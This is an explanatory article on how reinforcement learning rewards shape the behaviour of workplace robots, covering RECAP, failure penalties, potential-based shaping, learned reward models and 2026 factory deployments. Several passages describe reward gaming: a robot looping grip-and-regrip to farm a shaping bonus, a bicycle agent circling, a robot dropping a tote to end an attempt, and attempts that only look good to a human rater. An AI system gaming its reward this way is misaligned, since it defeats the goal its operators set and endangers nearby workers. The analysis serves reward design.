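# Using reinforcement learning rewards to make workplace robots productive and well behaved

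## How a reward changes what a robot does, and where such robots work

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries something, a person or a program gives the result a score, called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Robotics groups now apply this method to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Most VLAs first learn by copying people who steer a robot through a task many times. This teaches the basic skill, but it only trains the robot to match the demonstrations. With a reward, engineers can train for the result itself, such as moving more bins in an hour. But robots in warehouses and factories work around people, and a reward that measures only output will also affect how a robot behaves towards them, whether or not anyone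 intended that.

### One delivery, step by step

One example is a wheeled robot with two arms that carries totes (storage bins) from a rack to a packing station, along an aisle where people are picking goods. The robot's *state* is the information it has at a given moment: camera images, joint and wheel readings, and the instruction "take the blue tote to station 4". An *action* is its next short burst of arm and wheel movements. The *policy* is the learned rule, here a VLA, that turns the state into an action. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which are changed during training.

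The *reward* is a number that the training system attaches to what the robot did. It can be very sparse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, a study from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot and academic partners, trained 16 two-armed robots with a reward of 1 when an attempt ended in success and 0 at every other moment. Suppose the tote robot works under the same scheme, and a delivery counts as a success if the tote stands upright at the station within three minutes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt, so it comes to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The sums below leave that out.)

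A single number after three minutes gives little guidance about which of the robot's many movements deserve the credit. The training system therefore learns a *value function* as well, an estimate of the return still to be expected from a given state. With a reward of 1 or 0, that is simply the estimated chance of success. The *advantage* of an action is the reward it brought, plus the value of the state it led to, minus the value of the state before. Here is one delivery with invented numbers:

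| What happens | Value before | Reward | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grips the tote off-centre | 0.80 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| It sets the tote down and grips again; a worker steps into the aisle ahead | 0.65 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| It waits until the worker has finished | 0.90 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| It drives on and delivers in time | 0.88 | 1 | 0 (attempt over) | +0.12 |

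The return is 1, and the advantages add up to 0.20, the difference between that return and the 0.80 expected at the start. If the algorithm had credited every action with the final success, it would have made both the bad grip and the good one more likely.

The wait has a negative advantage because it used up some of the three minutes. Suppose the robot could instead have squeezed past the worker with a hand's breadth to spare, and that this would have led to a state worth 0.92. If the policy chose each option half the time, the value before the choice was their average, 0.90, so squeezing past has an advantage of +0.02. Training then makes the robot more likely to squeeze past, because the reward contains no term for the worker.

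How hard the push is depends on the algorithm. Wang and colleagues aim at a policy of this form:

π\*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) × exp( Q(s, a) / λ )

Here π_β is the policy before the update, Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and λ is a setting that limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. If Q is 0.92 for squeezing past and 0.88 for waiting, and λ is 0.02, the update multiplies the odds of squeezing past rather than waiting by e², or about 7.4. A robot that squeezed past half the time and waited otherwise would then squeeze past about 88% of the time, compared with 60% if λ were 0.1. So when λ is small, a difference of four percentage points in the estimated chance of success can determine how a robot behaves around a person.

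### In what sense a reward motivates

A reward affects a robot's behaviour only by changing the policy's parameters during training. In Wang and colleagues' system, the policy is the network that moves the arms, and its input consists of the robot's observations and the instruction, not the reward. The reward goes into a store of past attempts, which a separate learning program uses to update the policy. Comparing the reward to pay is misleading because this process doesn't require the robot to want or enjoy the reward.

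Thinking of reward as a wage also leads to wrong predictions. A worker can respond to a new bonus scheme the same afternoon, but a robot carries on as before until someone retrains it and loads the new parameters. Once training is over, the company can stop scoring the robot and the behaviour will remain. A deployed policy usually gets no reward, so a shift manager can't offer it a bonus for taking more care.

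*VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an exception, a VLA that keeps its parameters fixed after training but takes past rewards as input. At each step the network receives its previous action, the reward that followed and a marker for the end of an attempt, and it keeps a memory from one attempt to the next. In the simplest test, a robot arm was instructed to put a power adapter "into the plate" when there was both a green plate and a yellow one. Only one colour was correct, and only the reward indicated which. Over 44 runs, the success rate rose after the first attempt, once the robot had a reward to use.

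Even here, the reward works more as information than as an incentive. The network learned by imitation to follow rewards. The researchers trained it on records in which behaviour improves from one attempt to the next, and it learned to continue the pattern. For the plate task, they created such records after collecting the demonstrations, by giving the same demonstration a reward of 1 when green was the target and 0 when yellow was.

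The gains are moderate. On twelve simulated tasks, average success rose from 50.9% for the starting model to 63.4%, while a standard reinforcement learning method that does change the parameters reached 60.0%. On the six tasks outside the training set, success rose from 53.3% to 60.6%. Shi and colleagues also ran a rival memory-based method without the rewards, and it averaged 58.2%, which suggests that the rewards help, though the two methods also differ in other ways. With a real arm and real fruit, success on starfruit rose from 40% for the starting model to 67% by the fourth attempt, and on apples from 47% to 60%. Each fruit had 15 runs, so the gain on apples was two extra successes. On the first attempt, with no history to draw on, the new system did worse than the starting model on both fruits.

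### Where the learning happens

A robot can learn in simulation, in practice sessions on real hardware, or on the job. Simulation is the cheapest. The tote robot can drop ten thousand simulated bins and hit simulated workers without doing any harm, and an algorithm that learns from failures needs many of them. Shi and colleagues randomly varied the scenes when collecting their simulated training records so that the policy would not depend on one exact layout.

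Simulated aisles are cleaner than real ones. An analyst writing in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* estimates that simulation data brings a model to a score of 30 to 60, and data from real training grounds brings it to about 80. He estimates that only production-line data, which captures oil stains, shifting light and misplaced parts, takes the success rate above 98%. He gives no scale for the scores, so the ordering is more useful than the numbers.

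Practice on real robots slowly closes part of that gap. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a training centre in Cixi, in eastern China, where 40 robots rehearse jobs from nine local industries. Its operators expect a little over 90 hours of effective training a day in total, or about two and a quarter hours per robot. Wang and colleagues' robots reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea, and the procedure typically took only a few hours of real-world interaction on top of earlier training. The researchers call this deployment, but they chose the tasks themselves, so it lies somewhere between practice and work for a paying customer.

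Robots that learn on the job use the outcomes of the work itself. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 96 robots that improve a shared policy in this way, without new demonstrations, and *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports gains even on tasks that were not part of the training. The data come from real working conditions, but the robots' failed experiments also happen near people. If the tote robot tries out the squeeze in the aisle instead of in simulation, where a failure would harm no one, it makes a worker part of the trial without their consent.

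### What workplace robots achieved in 2026

Nearly all the figures on working robots come from the companies that build, sell or host them. The trial closest to the tote robot took place at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Siemens (2026) reported in April that a wheeled robot from the British firm Humanoid had picked up, carried and set down containers for human operators at a rate of 60 an hour. The robot ran for more than eight hours, with a success rate above 90%. Siemens says these results met the trial's targets, but a success rate just above 90% could still mean almost one failure in ten, each of which somebody has to deal with. Humanoid used NVIDIA's Isaac Lab software "for reinforcement learning and policy training", but Siemens does not specify which skill the robot learned that way. It could be grasping, driving or something less visible.

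At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, Kuavo robots from Leju Robotics load parts into machines. City News Service reports a success rate above 98% and a cycle time of 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Over a year, the robots ran for around 1,000 hours and produced more than 60,000 parts. That is roughly one part a minute, which is slower than the quoted cycle time implies. The robots could not hold the parts steadily at first and went through about 15,000 rounds of grasping training, with repeated changes to grip force and algorithms. It is unclear whether any of that training was reinforcement learning.

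AgiBot's work with Longcheer Technology, which makes tablets in Nanchang, has the best-documented link to reinforcement learning. In November 2025 the two companies announced a pilot in which robots learned directly on a pilot production line. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays AgiBot's claims that the robots learned new skills for precision manufacturing within tens of minutes, coped with shifts in the position of parts, and completed 100% of tasks over extended operation. AgiBot described the conditions as near-production. The 100% figure is hard to assess because AgiBot didn't give the number of attempts.

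By April 2026 the robots were working on Longcheer's regular line, placing tablets into test fixtures and sorting them afterwards. AGIBOT (2026) reported a throughput of up to 310 units an hour, a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds and a success rate of over 99%. One robot handling one unit per cycle would finish at most 190 an hour, so the 310 is probably the combined output of several robots. Our Today's *Chinese humanoid robots deployed on assembly lines for precision tasks* (2026) reported four robots working an eight-hour shift that month. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reported 2,283 tasks completed without an error in an eight-hour run. If that was the same shift and all four robots shared the work, each averaged about 71 tasks an hour.

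In a longer run in June, the robots worked for more than 64 hours over six days and performed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%, according to a second release from AGIBOT (2026). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports eight robots, which would mean about 127 tasks per robot per hour. It also describes the run as continuous, 24 hours a day, which does not fit with 64 hours in six days. The line produced 17,625 units over the same period. That is nearly four tasks per unit, so a "task" is evidently less than a finished tablet, and the hourly rates for April and June may not measure the same thing.

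It is unclear how much of this performance comes from rewards. In the April release AgiBot lists reinforcement learning among the system's ingredients without tying it to a skill, and in the June release it doesn't mention the method. An AgiBot executive quoted in AAP's *AGIBOT Makes Debut at Fortune Event with Full-Size Humanoid Robot AGIBOT A2* says that imitation covers about 80% of common tasks, with real-world reinforcement learning as a complement. Imitation probably accounts for most of the training, with rewards used to improve particular steps. On 27 November AgiBot announced that the robots had since taken on a new job, fitting speakers into the tablets. Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người AgiBot G2 "đứng dây chuyền" ráp loa* (2026) correctly notes that the 99.99% figure belongs to the earlier inspection work.

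High output does not show that a robot was trained with rewards. In a ten-hour package-sorting contest that the American company Figure AI staged in 2026, a human intern averaged 2.79 seconds a package and the robot 2.83, according to Money.bg's *Роботи вършат човешка работа над седмица без спиране*. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) traces the system's skills to about 500 hours of demonstrations by human operators and more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. The largest volumes come from a more specialised machine, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads trailers and containers. By the company's count, Stretch robots had unloaded more than 50 million boxes by December and were adding about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026).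 Humanoid robots operate on a far smaller scale. The logistics firm GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Such figures are hard to compare across sites, and in October 2026 AGIBOT (2026) proposed a common unit, the "Worken". It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a benchmark such as a human worker. A Kuavo that takes 37.5 seconds to do a job with a 15-second benchmark has a ratio of 0.4, so ten hours of its autonomous work count as four. The unit is better than a count of machines shipped because it excludes idle robots and hours under human control. However, it does not measure effects on people nearby, and neither do the results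 from Erlangen and Nanchang. Siemens and AgiBot both describe robots working with or alongside human operators, but neither reports the number of near misses, blocked aisles or complaints.

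## Writing a reward for output

So far the tote robot has earned a reward of 1 for a delivery within three minutes and 0 for anything else. A delivery in 40 seconds earns the same reward as one in 170, so training does little to make the robot faster. A company that wants more totes per hour needs a reward that is higher for faster deliveries.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, a paper from the American company Physical Intelligence, use a reward that suits almost any task with a clear ending:

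- At every step before the last, the reward is −1.
- At the last step, the reward is 0 if the attempt succeeded and −C_fail if it failed.

The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took. For a failed attempt, C_fail is also subtracted. Amin and colleagues describe C_fail as a large constant, chosen so that failed attempts have low values. How large it needs to be depends on the job, because it sets how many extra steps a failure counts as.

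### The price of a failure

Suppose engineers could train the tote robot to follow either of two policies. The careful one takes 300 steps per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while the hasty one takes 150 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones.

| | Careful policy | Hasty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −300 − 0.2 × C_fail | −150 − 0.4 × C_fail |
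| Expected return if C_fail is 500 | −400 | −350 |
| Expected return if C_fail is 1,000 | −500 | −550 |
| Successes per hour | 96 | 144 |
| Failures per hour | 24 | 96 |

The hasty policy saves 150 steps on each attempt but fails 20 percentage points more often. The two returns are equal when 0.2 × C_fail = 150, so the careful policy scores higher only if C_fail exceeds 750. With a C_fail of 500, a correctly working training algorithm would push the robot towards the hasty policy.

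A reward for throughput alone favours a hasty robot that makes 144 successful deliveries an hour over a careful one that makes 96. But it leaves out the work of dealing with failed deliveries. If each failure takes a worker two minutes, the hasty robot creates 192 minutes of extra work every hour, which is more than three people can do, while the careful robot creates 48 minutes.

Failures may also stop the robot. If each one stops it for 30 seconds, both policies deliver 80 totes an hour, and if the stoppage is any longer, the careful policy delivers more. This suggests setting C_fail to the robot time lost per failure, which is the stoppage plus the time it takes to make up the missed delivery. At 80 deliveries an hour, the robot makes one every 45 seconds, so a failure with a 30-second stoppage loses 75 seconds, or 750 steps, the same break-even point as before. This covers only the robot's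 time. The company still has to decide how many steps a minute of the worker's time is worth and add those steps to C_fail.

A reward without a step penalty can still trade reliability against speed through discounting. Many systems give a reward of 1 for success and multiply it by a discount factor γ for each step taken, so a delivery after n steps is worth γⁿ. With γ at 0.999, the careful policy has an expected return of 0.59 and the hasty one 0.52. With γ at 0.99, the careful policy's return falls to 0.04 and the hasty one's to 0.13. The two policies score equally when γ is about 0.998. An engineer who picks a discount factor to make training stable may also be deciding, without noticing, how much a failure counts against a faster delivery.

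A robot can also learn to give up if C_fail is low. Suppose the tote has slipped, and a rescue would take 600 steps and work one time in five. With C_fail at 2,000, the expected penalty is 600 + 0.8 × 2,000 = 2,200 for attempting the rescue and 2,000 for failing immediately. If the robot can end the attempt by letting the tote fall, it gets a higher expected reward for doing so. The rescue becomes worthwhile once C_fail is above 3,000.

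### Exceeding expectations

With this reward, the value function predicts how many steps the robot still needs, written as a negative number and lowered further by the risk of failure. Suppose it predicts 300 more steps as the robot reaches for a tote. The robot works for 50 steps, and the value function now predicts 230 more. Adding the reward and the change in value, as before, gives the advantage:

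A = −50 + (−230) − (−300) = +20

The robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. This lead is called a positive advantage, and it is what people mean when they say a robot is rewarded for exceeding expectations.

The expectation is based on past attempts rather than a manager's target, so it changes as the robot improves. Once training has made the quick grip normal, the value function will predict 280 steps at the start instead of 300, and the same performance will have an advantage of zero. This means that no fixed speed counts as fast enough. The calculation also doesn't separate skill from luck. If the prediction assumed a busy aisle and the aisle was empty, the robot's actions get credit for the time saved, and this error averages out only over many attempts.

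### How RECAP uses the advantage

Amin and colleagues call their method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Its unusual feature is that the policy learns from good and bad actions alike, with a label telling it which is which. One round works like this:

1. **Collect attempts.** Robots run the current policy. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, which determines the reward. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
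2. **Train the value function.** A neural network, smaller than the policy, looks at camera images and the instruction and predicts the return. It divides the possible returns into 201 bins and estimates a probability for each. The average over the bins is the value.
3. **Mark the actions.** For each moment in the data, the system looks 50 steps ahead and calculates the advantage. If this is above a threshold, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Actions taken by the human expert always get the positive label.
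4. **Train the policy.** The policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions, with the label as part of its input. In 30% of cases the system leaves the label out, so the policy also learns what robots do on average.
5. **Ask for improvements.** When the robot goes to work, its input always contains the positive label. It then produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

The engineers can repeat the round with new attempts. Each time, they start from the general model rather than the previous round's result, because they found that this helps avoid drift. The general model has already been through steps 2 to 4 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks.

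An example shows why asking for a positive label changes behaviour. Suppose the recorded robots re-gripped an off-centre tote in 30% of cases and drove on in the other 70%. Re-gripping received a positive label 80% of the time, and driving on received one 20% of the time. Positively labelled re-grips then make up 24% of all cases and positively labelled drive-ons make up 14%, so re-gripping accounts for 24/38, or 63%, of the positively labelled actions. A policy that accurately reproduces those actions will therefore re-grip 63% of the time instead of 30%.

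The general rule has a setting, β, for how strongly to ask:

π̂(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) × ( π_ref(a | positive, o) / π_ref(a | o) )^β

In this rule, o is what the robot observes, and π_ref is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. Setting β to 1 gives the 63% above, while setting it to 2 would make the robot re-grip 87% of the time. Amin and colleagues report that high values of β can produce overly aggressive motions. They ran their main tests at 1 and used values of about 1.5 to 2.5 only where these helped.

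They mostly adjusted the threshold instead. After the general training, they usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot did reliably but slowly, they counted only about 10% as positive. So in practice, "better than expected" means among the best 40% or 10% of recent actions, and a stricter threshold pushes harder for speed.

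The simple label discards the size of the advantage. Suppose a shortcut saves 20 steps nine times out of ten and tips over the tote the tenth time, at a loss of 750. On average, it loses 57 steps. But if the system labels each attempt by how it turned out, nine out of ten examples of the shortcut are positive. Asking for positive actions would then make the shortcut more common, even though C_fail was high enough to rule it out. Amin and colleagues cite a mathematical guarantee that their rule improves the policy, but it applies to an action's true average advantage, not to the label on a single outcome. A value function that predicts the failure in advance reduces the problem. Rare failures should still be checked separately, since a higher C_fail may not remove them.

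### What the experiments found

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on robots with two arms at fixed stations, so the results don't show how well it works for robots that drive among people. The robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes in a factory. Every task had a time limit, from 200 seconds for a double espresso to 600 seconds for a box, and human raters scored the attempts against several quality criteria. The researchers measured success rate and throughput, and compared the final policy with the same model trained only on demonstrations.

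The largest gains came on the harder jobs. Throughput more than doubled on espresso and on diverse laundry, where the test garment was a button-up shirt, one of the most difficult of the 11 types. The failure rate on both jobs roughly halved. The robots also learned from experts' corrections. For espresso, they trained on 414 attempts made on their own and 429 with corrections, and for diverse laundry on 450 and 287. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the doubling came from the step-cost reward and how much from the corrections.

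Folding T-shirts and shorts shows the reward's effect more clearly because the researchers used no corrections for that task. Four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and throughput rose by 50%. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. So a time-based reward can raise output by itself, at least for a robot that already does the job well.

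Box assembly improved less smoothly. Each round had 600 autonomous attempts (labeled "demonstrations" in an appendix) and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but was twice the starting level after the second, so a company that judged the method after one round would have concluded that it made the robot worse.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to correct one fault. They laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This suggests that a stricter definition of success is a practical way to change a particular behaviour. It is less clear that the reward alone caused the improvement. The main text says the robot learned without any intervention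 data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for this experiment alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones.

The researchers also compared RECAP with two established ways of using advantages, using the same data from the T-shirt task. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly raises the probability of actions with a high advantage but limits how far each update can move the policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies past actions and gives more weight to the better ones. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its robots worked more slowly, and PPO stayed stable only with a very tight limit on its updates.

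Amin and colleagues say that the shared data slightly favoured the rivals, since RECAP had helped to collect it. That seems doubtful for PPO, which normally learns from new attempts by the current policy but here had to learn from stored ones. The comparison is a good reason to prefer RECAP when every attempt uses a real robot, but it doesn't show that PPO would do worse in simulation, where new attempts are easy to generate.

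RECAP still needs a lot of human work. People label outcomes, reset the scene after each attempt and step in with corrections. The robots also explore very little beyond the random variation in what they already do, so the method is better suited to improving a skill than to discovering a new one.

All of these results come from the company that developed the method, and its two accounts of the espresso results don't match. The paper reports that the failure rate "roughly halves", but according to Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), the web article that accompanied the paper, the success rate more than doubled. If it rose to 90% from less than half of that, failures fell by more than four-fifths. The article also describes a long run in which a robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates in a working factory.

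### RECAP on other robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with 96 robots, tested RECAP on different hardware as a baseline for its own method. The robots were AgiBot G2s, and the starting policy had already learned from demonstrations and human corrections. For each task, two robots that had not helped collect the training data made 120 attempts in total.

| Task | Successes before RECAP | Successes after RECAP |
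|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 118 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
| Folding clothes | 103 of 120 | 110 of 120 |
| Charging a phone | 72 of 120 | 99 of 120 |
| Assembling a stool | 98 of 120 | 102 of 120 |
| Packaging a phone | 95 of 120 | 90 of 120 |

RECAP did worse than the policy it started from on two of the five tasks, though both losses are small enough to be due to chance. Among the gains, only the one on phone charging is too large to be due to chance. Average success rose from 81% to about 86%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from Physical Intelligence's figures.

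But the study tested a reduced version of RECAP. It ran for only one round, after which Physical Intelligence's own box-assembly robots had also got slower. The general model had not learned to use advantage labels beforehand. Each task had its own small value function, trained only on that task's data, instead of a large one trained on many tasks. Some tasks also had little new data, with just 48 attempts for flower arranging. The study measured successes but not speed, so it could have missed the main benefit of a penalty for each step. The results are weak evidence against RECAP itself, but they are a good reason for a company to be cautious about copying the central idea without the expensive preparation.

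### Paying for progress without creating loops

The step-cost reward gives the robot no information about whether it is on the right track until the attempt ends. Designers can add intermediate rewards, such as a bonus for picking up the tote. Researchers call this *shaping*, and it has gone wrong since the early days. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal without an equal penalty for riding away from it, the program learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly.

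The tote robot could do the same. Suppose it receives 60 each time it grips the tote, on top of the usual −1 per step, and that putting the tote back and gripping it again takes 40 steps. Each repetition then adds 20 to the return. A prompt delivery takes 300 steps and includes one grip, so its return is 60 − 300 = −240. With a limit of 1,800 steps, the robot could instead repeat the grip 37 times and deliver the tote after 1,780 steps. It would receive 38 bonuses, for a return of 2,280 − 1,780 = +500. Raising C_fail wouldn't help, because the attempt ends in success. The success rate would look perfect while throughput fell to about 20 totes an hour.

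Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which says how promising the state is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, or 1 if there is no discounting. The robot is paid for moving to a more promising state and charged the same amount for moving back. In the tote example, the potential could be 0 while the tote is on the rack, 60 while it is in the gripper and 0 once the attempt is over:

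| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grip the tote | +60 | +60 |
| Put it back | 0 | −60 |
| Grip it again | +60 | +60 |
| Deliver it, ending the attempt | 0 | −60 |
| Total | +120 | 0 |

Each repetition of the loop now earns nothing and still takes 40 steps. The deduction of 60 on delivery doesn't discourage delivering, because over a whole attempt the intermediate potentials cancel out, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every ending has a potential of 0 and all attempts start from the same state, every policy gets the same total from the extra rewards, so they can't change which policy is best. They only give the robot positive feedback earlier, at the moment of the grip.

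A timeout has to count as an ending. If the robot kept its 60 points when time ran out, it would score higher for holding a tote it had no chance of delivering than for failing empty-handed.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves. A bonus for gripping may be harmless in a particular warehouse, but someone has to check that it is. A potential leaves the best policy unchanged even if the designer gets its numbers badly wrong.

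The guarantee covers the best policy but doesn't extend to how quickly training finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that, on a simulated humanoid, potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them. That may matter more than speed to a team that would otherwise spend weeks adjusting bonuses.

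RECAP gets much of this benefit without any hand-written bonuses. If the potential is the value function itself, the reward plus the shaping term equals the advantage, which is the reward plus the new value minus the old value. The value function learns from data which grips tend to lead to quick deliveries, and the advantage credits those grips when they happen. Hand-written shaping is most useful early on, when the robot succeeds so rarely that a value function has little to learn from. The value function can't decide whether an attempt succeeded, so people did that in these experiments. Learned models that score the work can take over part of that job.

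### Open-ended speed or a target

The step cost is open-ended. Cutting a delivery from 300 steps to 299 is worth one point, and so is cutting it from 100 to 99. The pressure continues even if the packing station can't handle more totes. An alternative is to charge only for time beyond a target of n\* steps, so that a successful attempt of n steps has a return of

−max(0, n − n\*)

Say the station takes one tote every 30 seconds, and the engineers set the target at 300 steps. Neither the careful nor the hasty policy now loses any reward for time, so the careful one earns more whenever C_fail is positive. The station can handle 120 totes an hour, so half of the hasty robot's 48 extra deliveries an hour would have piled up there. The company loses the other 24 deliveries but has 72 fewer failures an hour to clean up.

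The target also allows for interruptions. With a target of 400 steps, a robot that normally needs 300 can wait up to ten seconds for a worker to clear the aisle without losing points. Under the open-ended reward, a ten-second wait loses 100 points. If C_fail is 750, the robot would earn more on average by squeezing past the worker than by waiting, as long as doing so raised the chance of failure by less than about 13 percentage points. A near miss that frightens the worker doesn't count as a failure.

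A capped target that is too tight has no effect. With a target of 100 steps, both policies are late, and the hasty one regains its full advantage of 150 steps. If the target is too loose, the robot may dawdle, because finishing in 300 steps earns the same as finishing in 160. The station may also get faster, and then someone has to notice and retrain the robots. A strict deadline, after which the attempt counts as a failure, gives a robot that is running late a strong reason to rush in the last few seconds. A penalty that grows gradually after the target avoids this.

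Physical Intelligence's experiments combine a deadline with an open-ended step cost, so they don't show which is better. Most of the failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time, so C_fail penalized both bad work and slowness, which the step cost already penalized. An engineer who raises C_fail to make robots more careful could therefore make them more hurried. Separate penalties for lateness and damage would prevent that.

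Open-ended pressure for output can keep making a robot faster after it has become reliable. In the T-shirt experiment, success was already above 90% after the first round, and further training continued to increase the robot's speed. As it approached the speed of the experts who had demonstrated the task, Amin and colleagues found it hard to correct. On a shared factory floor, a person who can't keep up with a robot is also less able to stop it from making a mistake, a risk that a throughput figure doesn't show.

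Some jobs don't need a separate reward for speed, because a robot that reacts too slowly fails anyway. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) rewarded only success on four such tasks, including balancing a ball and picking up moving objects. The average success rate rose from 42% to 97% with at most ten minutes of new robot data. But a slow tote delivery still counts as a success, so somebody has to decide what a saved second is worth. For a robot that feeds a station with a known pace, a sensible starting point is a target slightly faster than that pace, a penalty that grows gradually with lateness, and a C_fail that includes the clean-up. An open-ended per-step penalty makes more sense where the robot is the bottleneck and works away from people.

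## Scoring the work with learned reward models

Every reward in the previous section depends on someone or something judging whether an attempt succeeded. In Physical Intelligence's experiments, people made these judgments. A warehouse with a dozen tote robots, each making 120 attempts an hour, would need 1,440 judgments an hour, which is a strong reason to automate the judging.

### Sensors, people and models

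The simplest way to score a robot's work automatically is with a fixed sensor. A barcode reader at the packing station can confirm that the right tote has arrived, and a scale can show whether anything fell out on the way. Such sensors are fast and rarely wrong about the one thing they measure. But engineers have to install and program them for each task, and a barcode reader may register a tote even if it is lying on its side.

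A person can judge almost any task from a video, including details nobody thought of beforehand, but judging is slow. If a robot makes 120 attempts an hour and each video takes five seconds to judge, one robot takes up ten minutes of every hour, so six robots would keep one person busy all day. A robot can also learn to produce attempts that only look good to the person watching.

A visual reward model takes the video and the written instruction and outputs a score. It needs no new hardware beyond a camera. The same model can score totes, drawers and laundry, but its errors are harder to predict than a sensor's.

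In simulation, the work can be scored exactly without a learned reward model, because the simulator records where every object is. Researchers compare reward models against this true completion signal. If a robot learns well from the true signal but badly from a reward model, the problem is in the reward model.

### How RoboReward learned to score videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, built two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They started from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. They then trained it to give each attempt a score at the end:

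- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement is missing.
- 4: a single minor requirement is missing.
- 5: the final state meets every requirement.

The main difficulty was a shortage of failures. The largest public collection of robot videos, Open X-Embodiment, consists mostly of successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes can learn to give everything a 5. Lee and colleagues created failures from the successful videos. They cut some videos off before the robot finishes the job and changed the instructions for others. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Other AI models wrote the new instructions and filtered out bad examples. The researchers also added videos from RoboArena, a project in which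 people had scored real successes and failures.

Without the invented failures, the smaller model's average error on a test set of 2,831 human-checked examples rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. On the RoboArena videos alone, the error hardly changed. A company that tested a reward model only on videos resembling its training data could easily miss this weakness.

The larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models in the comparison, which included general-purpose models that OpenAI and Google released in 2025. Its error ranged from 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place videos to 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel. A company should therefore measure such a model's error on the company's own robots and cameras before relying on it.

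Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks that were not in the reward model's training data. For comparison, they trained the same arm with labels from a person and with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
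| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gains from RoboReward are too large to be luck. The remaining gap to human labels is less certain, since it is only five trials on the first task and two on the second. Still, the results suggest that a reward model can replace much of the human labelling for short tasks. Lee and colleagues leave longer jobs with several stages to future work. A tote delivery is closer to those jobs, since the robot has to grip the tote, drive and set it down.

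### How VLAC scores progress along the way

A score at the end doesn't show which of the robot's movements helped. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with VLAC, a model that compares two pictures from the same attempt. It outputs a positive number if the second picture shows more progress toward the goal and a negative number if it shows less. A separate output indicates whether the task is done.

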